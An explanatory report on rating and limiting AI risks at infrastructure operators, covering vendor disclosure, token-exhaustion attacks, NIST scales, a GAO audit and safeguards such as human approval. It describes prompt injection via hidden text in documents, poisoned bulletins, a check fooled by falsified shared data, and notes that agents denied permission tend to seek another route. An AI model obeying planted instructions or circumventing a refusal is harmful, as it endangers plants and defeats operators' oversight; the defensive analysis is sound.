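Buyers can at least ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, an operator with SBOMs can quickly find out which of its products use that library. CISA and its partners hold that the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software. A G7 working group has discussed additional entries for AI, and Thapa and colleagues recommend AI bills of materials to make dependencies visible. These lists help most with known flaws in known components.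 A utility can learn from one that a controller contains a certain model, but not whether the model gives bad advice.

### AI features inside industrial devices

Vendors build AI into industrial devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency, and CISA expects later devices to help engineer and modify control functions. CISA warns that vendor secrecy may prevent operators from learning which functions connect to the outside or alter normal engineering procedures. A review of only the AI projects a utility has approved would miss these features.

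CISA and its partners suggest that operators address AI features in the purchase contract. The vendor should describe every AI feature, state where the model runs, and supply a software bill of materials (SBOM). The operator should be able to switch AI features off and should ask whether the device can work without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud. The agencies also want vendors to notify customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors' usual notices about software flaws might not cover such problems, because a model can give dangerous advice even when its code has no bugs.

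A national grid company can follow this advice more easily than a small town, which may have to accept a vendor's standard terms. The town can still ask which features it can disable, and test whether the pump runs properly without them. It should be most cautious about features that use language models, since the agencies think such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

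### Tools that staff use without approval

Some AI never appears in a purchase contract because employees start using it on their own, a practice researchers call shadow AI. An engineer might paste a controller's program into a public chatbot to find a fault, or ask it to summarise an incident report, and so give a company outside the utility a description of the plant. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) lists unapproved AI tools among the risks from within an organisation, along with exposure of sensitive data and reliance on inaccurate or manipulated answers.

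Many companies that encouraged staff to use AI heavily have since tried to cut the cost. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks* warned that tight limits may push employees towards unapproved services. The article also describes small agents that employees build and then forget, which keep running in the background and may still have working accounts after their makers change jobs. These are the opinions of consultants and software vendors, who offer no figures, and nobody has published a reliable count of unapproved tools at infrastructure operators.

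A reviewer cannot rate a tool that nobody has reported. Network logs can show which AI services staff computers connect to, but not whether an engineer has photographed a screen with a personal phone. Technicians are more likely to be candid about what they use if admitting it will not mean losing a useful tool without a replacement, so an approved assistant may reduce the risk of unreported use more than a ban would. It would still have the other weaknesses of assistants, but the utility could log and limit its use.

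### Exhausted quotas and budgets

AI companies often charge by the token and limit how many tokens a customer may use in a given period. In October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CISA and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies published guidance on what happens when an organisation runs out of tokens. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies distinguish between denial-of-tokens attacks, in which someone uses up the victim's quota or triggers its rate limits so that legitimate users cannot use the service, and denial-of-wallet attacks, in which someone runs up the victim's bill with complex requests or loops that make a model keep processing its own output.

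Agents are especially easy to run up a bill with, because they may reread earlier material at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, *n* steps require it to process

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

Ten steps take 55,000 tokens, and a hundred steps take 5,050,000, about 92 times as many. An attacker may therefore cause a large bill by hiding a few lines of text in a document, such as a contradiction or a pointless puzzle. Some providers charge less for repeated material, which lowers the bill, but it still grows faster than the number of steps.

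Evidence of real attacks is mixed. According to IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*, the security company Bitsight had found much discussion of such attacks on criminal forums by July 2026 but no confirmed case. There is more evidence of access-key theft. The consulting firm Thoughtworks describes a campaign, uncovered by Aikido Security, in which malicious add-ons for JetBrains programming tools stole developers' AI keys. Criminals resell access to such keys, and the victim pays for the use. Thoughtworks cites an estimate that a single compromised account could cost about $100,000 a day.

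Spending limits prevent runaway bills, but the assistant stops working when it reaches the limit, so an attacker who drives up usage can cause a loss of service if the limit is set carelessly. The agencies propose dividing AI use into three tiers. Cyber defence and incident response come first and have reserved capacity, followed by core business functions, then routine tasks such as drafting emails, which the organisation can slow down. They acknowledge that reserved capacity costs more. They also advise infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready, which would help equally during a provider outage.

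### How the published taxonomies divide these weaknesses

Reviewers can start from existing catalogues of AI weaknesses and attacks. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates predictive from generative AI and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI, grouped by what each one achieves, from reconnaissance to final damage. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a 2025 list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models and a similar list for agents, released in December 2025.

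A single incident can fall into several categories. Thapa and colleagues point out that conventional lists of attacks would split their grid scenario among prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, model misuse and deception of the operator. The table shows where each taxonomy puts the weaknesses of assistants and agents, and whether an operator can remove them.

| Weakness | NIST (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP lists | Full fix? |
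|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect attacks on generative AI | A technique with direct and indirect forms | First entry on the language-model list; "goal hijack" on the agent list | None known |
| Excessive permissions | No class of its own | Covers attackers' misuse of an agent's tools | "Excessive agency"; identity and privilege abuse | Yes, with ordinary access control |
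| Corrupted retrieval sources | Part of indirect prompt injection | RAG poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses; memory and context poisoning | Partly; a trusted source can still be wrong |
| Compromised models, libraries and tools | Supply-chain attacks, mainly through data and models | AI supply chain compromise | An entry on each list | Yes for known software flaws; no for hidden backdoors |
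| Undisclosed AI in devices | No class of its own | No class of its own | No entry of its own | Yes, if the vendor discloses it and the operator can disable it |
| Unapproved use by staff | Left out | Left out | Left out | No; policy and monitoring reduce it |
| Exhausted quotas or budgets | Attacks on availability | Denial of service; cost harvesting | "Unbounded consumption" | Mostly, with limits and a fallback |
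| Wrong answers without an attacker | Left out | Left out, except where attackers exploit them | "Misinformation" | None known |

NIST and MITRE aim to describe attacks, so their work leaves out errors that a model makes without an attacker. A reviewer who used only those two sources could overlook an assistant that invents a vibration limit. OWASP's lists cover invented answers but not attacks that feed false live readings to sensor models, which NIST and MITRE both include. None of these sources covers unapproved use of AI by staff, because they describe weaknesses in AI systems and this is a gap in what the organisation knows about its own staff. They also don't cover what a wrong answer would do to a particular pump.

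Operators can fix the ordinary flaws with methods they already use for other software, such as narrow permissions, checked updates and limits on use. Prompt injection, hidden backdoors and invented answers will remain to some degree in any system built on current language models, but fixing the ordinary flaws can limit the harm they do. For example, if an agent without write access to plant systems follows a hidden instruction to change a pump's alarm threshold, the change will fail.

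## Rating the risk: likelihood, impact and the first US sector assessments

A utility that has listed its threat sources and the weaknesses of its AI systems will usually have more problems than it can fix in a year. Its reviewers therefore rate each harmful event by likelihood and impact, and deal with the highest-rated first. When US agencies first assessed AI risks sector by sector, in January 2024, nearly all of them left out likelihood.

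### From likelihood and impact to a level of risk

NIST has reviewers estimate likelihood in three steps. They first judge how likely an attacker is to attempt an attack, or how likely an error, fault or natural event is to occur. They then judge how likely the event is to cause harm once it has begun, and finally combine the two judgements. The chance of an attempted attack depends on the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. The chance that the attack causes harm depends on the attacker's capability, the severity of the operator's weaknesses, and conditions such as whether the system has a network connection.

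NIST calls the result a likelihood score because reviewers assign it from evidence and experience rather than calculating a strict statistical probability. For errors, faults and natural events, however, NIST ties the levels to frequencies, which the table shows alongside a condensed version of its impact scale.

| Level | How often an error, fault or natural event occurs | Impact |
|---|---|---|
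| Very high | More than 100 times a year | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 10 to 100 times a year | The organisation cannot perform a main function, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 times a year | Main functions continue much less effectively; people suffer significant but not life-threatening harm |
| Low | Less than once a year, but more than once in ten years | Main functions are noticeably less effective; people suffer minor harm |
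| Very low | Less than once in ten years | Negligible effects |

NIST offers example tables for combining the ratings, which organisations can adapt. The table below gives the overall likelihood, abbreviated as VL (very low), L (low), M (moderate), H (high) or VH (very high).

| Attempted or occurs ↓ / Then causes harm → | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | L | M | H | VH | VH |
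| High | L | M | M | H | VH |
| Moderate | L | L | M | M | H |
| Low | VL | L | L | M | M |
| Very low | VL | VL | L | L | L |

Reviewers then look up the overall likelihood and the impact in another table to find the level of risk.

| Overall likelihood ↓ / Impact → | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| Moderate | VL | L | M | M | H |
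| Low | VL | L | L | L | M |
| Very low | VL | VL | VL | L | L |

At the water utility whose pump model drifted after engineers fitted new impellers, missed warnings are highly likely at every station. Where a standby pump starts automatically, a missed warning is very unlikely to interrupt the supply, so the overall likelihood is low. If the reviewers rate the impact of an interruption there as moderate, the risk is low. Where a single pump supplies a hospital, a missed warning is highly likely to cut off the water and the impact is high, so the risk is high.

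The service bulletin would be altered only by an attacker. The reviewers might think it unlikely that someone will tamper with the manufacturer's website, but highly likely that a false vibration limit would damage a pump if it reached the technicians. The overall likelihood would then be moderate, and since the impact is also moderate, so would the risk be. The utility would deal with the hospital's pump first, the bulletin next and the other station last.

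Impact counts for more than likelihood in these tables. A very likely event with a low impact is a low risk, while an unlikely event with a very high impact is a moderate one. However, an event that occurs less than once in ten years can never rate above moderate, even if it would certainly kill many people. The frequency scale suits office computers, which fail often, better than dams or refineries, so operators of dangerous equipment have good reason to adapt it.

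Broad levels also produce many ties. On NIST's 100-point version of the scale, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so risks scoring 22 and 78 get the same label. Risks scoring 79 and 80 get different labels, and NIST warns that borderline cases like these can change the order of the whole list. It advises reviewers to separate tied risks by asking how soon each would do harm, whether it could happen repeatedly, and whether it would set off others.

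### Expected loss from an assistant and an agent

Some operators prefer to express risk in money, which makes it easier to compare with the cost of a safeguard. The usual measure is

expected yearly loss = probability of the event in a year × loss if it happens.

Suppose a utility uses two AI systems, an assistant that answers technicians' questions and an agent that can change pump settings. The reviewers are fairly confident in their estimate of how often the assistant errs, because its wrong answers are common enough to count. They can agree only on a range for the agent's error rate.

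| System | Probability in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 30% | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Agent B, lowest estimate | 0.5% | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Agent B, highest estimate | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |

The agent is the greater risk if its probability exceeds 1.5 per cent ($300,000 divided by $20 million). Two competent reviewers who put the probability at 1 and 2 per cent would rank the systems in opposite orders, and neither could prove the other wrong because the utility has no history of such events. Prompt-injection tests measure how often an attempt succeeds against a model, but not how many people will attack this agent or whether the pump's other protections would stop a bad setting.

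Simulation can account for the whole range of possible losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that breaks a cyber risk into factors that reviewers can quantify. A computer then repeatedly draws random values for those factors and calculates the average loss. Cyber insurers have pushed for this kind of calculation because it puts risk in financial terms.

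Reviewers still have to decide how likely each value in the range is. If they treat every probability between 0.5 and 5 per cent as equally likely, the agent's average loss is $550,000 a year, and the agent is worse than the assistant in about 78 per cent of draws. If they instead give every doubling the same chance, so that the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 per cent as between 2 and 4 per cent, the average loss falls to about $390,000 and the agent is worse in only 52 per cent of draws. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed distribution.

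NIST's example tables would rate the two systems equally. If the harm comes from mistakes rather than attacks, the assistant's event occurs about once every three years, which is "low", and the agent's occurs less than once in ten years, which is "very low" across the whole range of the estimate. These percentages count only events that cause harm, so the chance that an event causes harm once it occurs is "very high" for both. The overall likelihood is then moderate for the assistant and low for the agent. If the utility rates a $1 million loss as moderate and a $20 million loss as very high, both systems are moderate risks, and the result doesn't show that one estimate varied tenfold.

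Two risks with the same expected loss can affect an operator differently. A utility can budget for a $1 million loss about every three years, but a $20 million loss might exceed everything a small town can borrow, and a wrong pump setting could also injure people. This is why NIST lets reviewers record different kinds of impact separately. For the agent, the most useful entry would give the range, the 1.5 per cent threshold at which the ranking changes, and the largest loss the utility could survive.

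### The audit of the first 17 sector assessments

The first sector assessments contained almost no estimates of likelihood. Sector risk management agencies prepared them under an October 2023 executive order, one for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one for election systems. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (December 2024) evaluates all 17 against six activities that the auditors drew from federal guidance, including NIST's, and checked with experts. An assessment fully addressed an activity if it covered every element of that activity, and partly addressed it if it covered at least one but not all.

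| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks (threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact) | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

All 17 assessments listed actual or possible uses of AI, such as spotting inefficiencies in operations or improving surveillance. According to the Department of Homeland Security, they included more than 150 beneficial uses in total. Most also described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts. Only one gave the likelihood of a threat exploiting a vulnerability, and none covered every element of risk. None measured the level of risk by combining likelihood and impact. Officials could therefore learn from them that AI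 might fail or help attackers, but not which uses posed the greatest risk.

Sixteen assessments listed safeguards, including testing, backup systems, switches to shut down a compromised AI system, and records of where training data came from. None fully matched these safeguards to risks. One described the risks of using AI to run communications networks and mentioned multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable, but it did not name the strategies. Another listed safeguards against attacks that use AI, but it did not link the safeguards to particular risks.

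GAO says the agencies matched safeguards to risks poorly partly because they had not assigned risk levels. Without those levels, the agencies could not decide which safeguards mattered most, but they could still have linked safeguards to risks. An agency can record that backup pumps protect against a bad forecast without knowing how often forecasts are bad. Seven assessments included some of these links but no risk levels.

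The auditors did not name the sectors behind particular findings, because the assessments might contain sensitive information, but they published a total for each sector, which makes it possible to match some findings to sectors. The assessment for government facilities left four activities unaddressed, and only four activities in the tally were left unaddressed by any assessment. It must therefore be the one that identified neither risks nor safeguards. By the same reasoning, the water assessment fully addressed only AI uses and safeguards, and only partly documented its method.

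The agencies blamed the gaps on the 90-day deadline, rapid changes in how their sectors used AI, and a lack of data on uses and risks. GAO added that the guidance from Homeland Security was incomplete. Its template had sections for the method, uses of AI, risks and safeguards, but none for likelihoods, risk levels or links between safeguards and risks. The agencies did well on the items in the template and badly on the missing ones, so the template probably explains more of the gaps than the deadline does. It doesn't fully excuse the agencies, because NIST had published its method in 2012 and GAO was judging them partly by that standard. Lack of consultation was not the main problem, since 17 of 18 private-sector councils told GAO that the agencies had asked for their views.

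CISA issued a revised template in August 2024. It added percentages or rankings, along with sections on specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, on risks that cross sectors, and on which safeguards applied to which uses of AI. GAO judged that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. CISA officials said that a separate Department of Homeland Security framework, published that November, covered impact but not likelihood. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to close the gaps, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026.

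Inside companies, it may be unclear who should rate the risk. At a workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to one another. Organisations were also often unsure how to use NIST's AI risk framework alongside its older cybersecurity framework. An expected-loss calculation needs someone with the authority to choose between a likelihood of 1 per cent and 2 per cent and take responsibility for the choice. A well-staffed company is more likely to have such a person than a small utility.

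### Can anyone estimate the likelihood?

CISA officials told GAO that the sectors had limited historical data on AI and might continue to lack it. Arguably, an invented likelihood is worse than none, because managers will treat it as a measurement. NIST accepts part of this argument, warning that numbers lose much of their rigour when they hide reviewers' subjective judgements, and that people may not know whether a difference between two results is meaningful.

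But data are scarce mainly for newer AI systems, especially agents that can act on equipment. CSET points out that operators have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years. The water utility can count the pump failures its model missed, and NIST's frequency scale was made for that kind of record. The lack of data on agents did not justify leaving out the likelihood of a faulty forecast.

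Where data are scarce, reviewers can give a range and revise it as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which software recalculates every probability when one changes. The starting values combine expert opinion, test results and any available historical data. Each estimate can carry a weight based on the expert's confidence, which is a weakness because confident experts are not always accurate.

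A single incident elsewhere can justify a much larger change in the estimated probability of a rare event than several years without an incident. If reviewers consider yearly probabilities of 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent equally likely for Agent B, their average estimate is 2.75 per cent. After three years without an incident, the average falls only to about 2.6 per cent, because three such years are likely under either figure. If the event instead happened within a year at a similar utility using the same agent, the average would rise to about 4.6 per cent and the expected loss from $550,000 to about $920,000.

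Reviewers can also break an event into a scenario, a sequence of steps that each have to succeed. For an attack on Agent B, they might estimate a 20 per cent chance that someone plants a hostile instruction during the year, a 50 per cent chance that the agent reads it, a 20 per cent chance that it obeys, and a 50 per cent chance that no other protection stops the change. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the probability of harm is

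0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent a year.

The separate figures are more useful than the answer. The utility can test how often the agent obeys and whether the other protections work, which leaves the attacker's behaviour as the main guess. The answer is sensitive to errors in the estimates: doubling every estimate would give 16 per cent, and halving every estimate would give about 0.06 per cent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to attackers who use AI. It models each attack scenario without AI, estimates how AI would change the separate factors, and reports how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total.

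A reviewer who distrusts all these estimates can rank events by their worst consequence, which NIST calls an impact-oriented analysis. The team starts from outcomes it cannot tolerate, such as a hospital without water, and works backwards to whatever could cause them. Agent B would then come before Assistant A whatever the probability. This keeps the operator from dismissing a disaster because nobody has seen one yet. However, it doesn't rank disasters against each other, and it can draw attention away from frequent smaller failures that do more harm in total. It could also lead a utility to spend heavily on defending against a nearly impossible attack. NIST notes that reviewers can miss risks if they use only one starting point, and suggests checking the list from another.

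The objection is a strong argument against giving a new agent a single precise figure, but a much weaker one against rating the agent at all. An operator that leaves the likelihood blank still has to decide where to spend its money, and it then relies on an unwritten guess that nobody can check.

### Failures that spread between systems

Even a careful list can mislead reviewers who rate each component separately. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that sorting AI risks by type of attack, stage of development or kind of asset leaves out how a failure spreads from one system to another. They propose five dimensions of risk instead, and illustrate them with the grid company whose AI assistant gives a controller bad advice.

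| Dimension | What reviewers examine | What happens at the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What AI newly enables attackers and defenders to do | An attacker uses AI to tailor the deception to the company |
| Infiltration pathways | How tampering enters through data, models and suppliers | The attacker corrupts a document source, a model update or another channel the assistant relies on |
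| Cross-system propagation | How a failure spreads | Other tools reuse the false information, and changed settings put stress on neighbouring systems |
| Control authority | Who or what really decides the outcome | A controller with little time accepts advice that looks consistent with procedure |
| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from the failure | Staff diagnose the problem late, and it is unclear whether the vendor or the company should act |

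A reviewer who assessed these parts separately could rate each as a modest risk, because the assistant only gives advice, the controller is trained, the documents come from a known supplier, and the neighbouring company has its own protections. The danger comes from the order of events. The false document matters because the controller has no time to check it, and the controller's mistake matters because other tools have already copied the same information. The five dimensions can overlap or occur in a different order, so they work better as questions about a scenario than as categories for sorting it.

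Shared AI products make separate ratings even less reliable. Suppose ten grid companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious failure caused by an assistant. If the failures are independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one company will fail and almost no chance that all ten will. If all ten rely on the same corrupted source and would fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 1 per cent. Each company's rating and the average number of failures are the same in both cases. But when all ten fail together, none can draw power from the others, as a company failing alone could.

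The speed of a failure also affects its impact. Thapa and colleagues note that physical faults may take hours to spread, which gives staff time to respond, whereas automated systems that exchange data may pass on an error faster than anyone can investigate it. They warn that automatic protection could amplify a disturbance if several AI systems react to one another. A reviewer who assumes that staff will step in should therefore check how long they would take to contain an error after the first wrong output.

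Thapa and colleagues describe the public evidence for these cascades as sparse, partly because such failures are hard to observe. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, they assigned 157 to capability emergence but only 23 to cross-system propagation, and their grid case is hypothetical. Cascades without AI are well documented. The 2003 blackout is a good reason to look for connections, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger. The framework also has no scale or formula, so a team that used it alone would have a better description of the risk but no priority list.

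NIST's guide already addresses part of this criticism. It advises reviewers to give higher priority to a risk that is likely to set off others. It also warns that reviews of a single computer system tend to overlook risks from its connections, and that several risks arising together can do more harm than the worst of them would alone. The criticism therefore applies mainly to reviewers who fill in the tables for one system and stop there. For the altered bulletin, following NIST's advice would mean finding out which work orders and other tools reuse the assistant's answers, and giving the bulletin higher priority if many do.

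A single utility can trace those links inside its own organisation, but it usually cannot see how many others load the same bulletins or run the same model. An agency that assesses a whole sector is better placed to ask, and it can record the answer in the section of CISA's revised template on risks that cross sectors.

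## Limiting what the AI can do, and testing it before use

Once reviewers have rated the risks of an AI system, the operator can accept them, stop using the system, or reduce them by restricting and testing it. The main official advice on restricting and testing AI in plants is the December 2025 guidance that CISA and Australia's cyber agency wrote with seven partner agencies. BP and several security vendors also contributed. The guidance has four principles: understand the risks AI brings, consider whether AI suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It is voluntary and neither creates legal duties nor overrides existing ones.

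### Whether the job needs AI

The agencies advise operators to check whether an established technology does the job before turning to AI. Operators should compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and ask whether their staff can maintain an AI system. A model may also need new servers and data links, which give attackers more targets.

In the guidance's fictional generator assessment, the project must cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent to succeed. It must also improve overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how productively a machine runs, by 10 per cent. Data collection may use no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth, and the operator must protect the data and log any access or changes. False alarms must be "rare" and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

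With these figures, the operator can tell whether the project has failed, but the example gives no number for "rare" and sets no limit on missed failures. A water utility would need both for its pumps. It should also compare the model with the best conventional alternative. Suppose its pumps are out of service for 200 hours a year, so a 25 per cent reduction would bring the total down to 150. If a simple alarm at a fixed vibration limit would cut it to 155, a model that met the target would save only five more hours, which may not justify a new connection to the plant.

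### Sending data out of the plant

The agencies prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant network. For the pump model, a program inside the plant could copy the vibration and temperature readings every hour to a server in a buffer zone between the plant and office networks. The model reads the copy and sends its forecast to a planner, who schedules an inspection. An attacker who takes over the model can send the planner a false forecast but has no connection to the PLC. To prevent data from flowing back into the plant, the utility can install a data diode, a device whose hardware can transmit only one way.

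A one-way link still passes tampered sensor data to the model, and a thief can still steal the copied readings from the server. The link also suits only AI that gives advice, because an AI system that adjusts a pump needs a route back into the plant, and a model built into a controller is already inside it.

Many operators have AI that can write to their control systems, or cannot rule it out. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the deployments in operation, 26 per cent could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent.

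In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants that follow the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should have little to fear from AI that vendors build into equipment. Under those standards, operators divide equipment into zones and allow only listed communications between them, so an AI feature that tries to contact its maker without approval fails to connect. This helps less when the operator has approved the connection because the product needs it, since the zone boundary does not check whether a permitted command is sensible.

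### Checks between the AI and the controller

Where AI does send commands, Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking the AI's target values against the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with values that staff enter. Hoffman suggests four kinds of check, which the table applies to a hypothetical pumping station running at 5 bar of pressure.

| Check | Rule at this station | AI's request | Result |
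|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment limits | 3 to 8 bar | 9 bar | The controller rejects it |
| Speed of change | No more than 0.5 bar a minute | 5.8 bar immediately | The pressure rises over 96 seconds |
| Normal operating range | 4 to 6 bar | 6.5 bar | The controller alerts staff |
| Human sign-off | Any change to safety settings | A lower threshold for the low-pressure alarm | Nothing changes until a person agrees |

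A request for 4.2 bar would pass all these checks, even if firefighters were drawing on the mains and needed more pressure. Fixed limits stop extreme values, but only a check that uses the plant's current state can catch an ordinary value requested at the wrong moment.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a power grid on which software asked for solar sites to export more power. An automatic check predicted whether each request would push the voltage too high. When an attacker falsified the data that the software and the check shared, the check approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests. A check that also used independent readings from smart meters approved 3.1 per cent. However, it also rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, all within 1 per cent of the voltage limit, and attackers who adapted to it got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through. Xia deliberately chose requests near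 the limit, so the error rates would probably be lower in everyday operation. Reviewers still have reason not to count an automatic check as a second safeguard if it relies on the same data as the AI.

Thapa and colleagues call the general approach bounded deployment. The operator limits the AI's permissions, tools and connections, keeps a way to undo its actions, and requires human approval at set points.

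### Human approval

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If the AI only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it updates the control logic itself, the agencies suggest having a person step in at certain points, for example when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

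People do not always use that chance well. Researchers have found automation bias in fields such as aviation and medical diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

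Time pressure and repetition can also turn approval into a habit. Software workers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were still formally involved but might check only whether the agent had finished or the result looked plausible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent take any action without asking them, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do.

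Workload explains part of this. If an agent makes 240 requests in an eight-hour shift and each needs two minutes of thought, reviewing them takes the entire shift. Pilots in research cited by *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected checking every recommendation. An attacker could exploit this, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

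Control-room staff may do better than these studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real jobs found much weaker evidence or none. The research on time pressure is also inconsistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI. Trained controllers know their plant and are accountable for what happens there. But none of these studies observed controllers at a utility, and expertise does not give controllers more time to make a decision.

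Operators can therefore make approval more reliable by asking for it rarely and giving the reviewer independent evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can "independently see into the loop". At the pumping station, a controller who must approve a lower pressure should see the gauge readings as well as the AI's account of them. The system must also enforce a refusal, because agents denied permission tend to look for another way to do the task.

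### Safety decisions and language models

The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because the models may be unreliable and may invent answers. Many plants use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and shuts the process down when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, but they cannot test every answer a language model might give. The agencies count some of these fixed-rule systems as a simple kind of AI, so their advice does not rule out automated safety systems.

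It is less clear when advice becomes a safety decision. An assistant that tells a technician a pump can run until the weekend has not formally made a decision, but the technician may have no other source for that limit. A cautious operator would treat such advice as a safety decision whenever an error could hurt someone and nobody would check the advice against an independent source.

Tests of an assistant should therefore cover its recommendations as well as its diagnoses. A model may diagnose a fault correctly and then propose something that breaks a procedure, exceeds its authority or causes physical harm. *ADMITBench* (2026) is a framework for such tests in industrial plants, and its scoring does not let a good diagnosis compensate for a dangerous proposal. The first release covers only two plant profiles, and *ADMITBench* says the release does not yet establish that a model is ready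 for use.

### Falling back to conventional or manual control

The agencies say that every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They want operators to set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum accuracy, and to include instructions for bypassing the AI in their safety and incident plans. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

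The fallback for the pump model is the old inspection schedule, which works only if the utility still has staff with the skills and time to inspect pumps. A utility that justified the model by cutting its maintenance team would no longer have that fallback.

Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports another SANS survey, which found that the people who would have to run plants by hand had little confidence that they could. Of 696 practitioners, 15 per cent said they could safely run critical processes by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they partly could, and 40 per cent did not know. Every security chief who answered a smaller survey expected operations to continue after a complete compromise of office IT, either on isolated plant systems or temporarily by hand. But only 14 per cent of them routinely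 ran technical tests, and they required plant managers and front-line staff to take part in only 58 per cent of their exercises.

Working without central control is harder than working without one AI model, so these figures probably understate how many plants could cope with switching a model off. They are a better guide to what would happen if the AI damaged the control system, or if staff had to disconnect that system to remove an intruder. SANS recommends testing fallback plans at least once a year with the staff who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

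### What to demand of vendors

Operators depend on vendors for many of these limits, and the agencies advise them to demand products that are secure by design, disclose their AI features and let operators switch those features off. The operator should carry out security audits or obtain proof that the vendor does. Contracts for cloud services should state who protects the data, who responds to an incident and who may inspect the records. If a vendor is based abroad, the operator should also consider that a foreign government may be able to give the vendor orders.

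There may still be no company responsible for the system as a whole. Hoffman found that an AI system in a plant typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the maker of the control equipment, and that none of these companies documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controllers. The operator can ask each company what its component can write to, then try sending a harmless command through the whole system to a test controller.

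### Testing in stages

The agencies want operators to begin on equipment built for testing, where quick, simple tests find mistakes early. Operators should then move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated process. The AI should enter the working plant only after enough of this testing, and testing should continue there. The agencies don't say how to organise that last stage, but a cautious utility could divide it in two, as the table does for the pump model.

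| Stage | What the utility does | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the model on old readings and a software pump | Poor forecasts and basic errors | Delays and faults in real equipment |
| Hardware in the loop | Connects a real PLC to a simulated pump and stages faults | Timing problems, incompatible equipment, failed fallbacks | Conditions that the simulation leaves out |
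| Production, forecasts hidden | Lets the model read live data while staff work as before | False alarms and sensor problems at the real site | Most faults, because few occur, and staff reactions |
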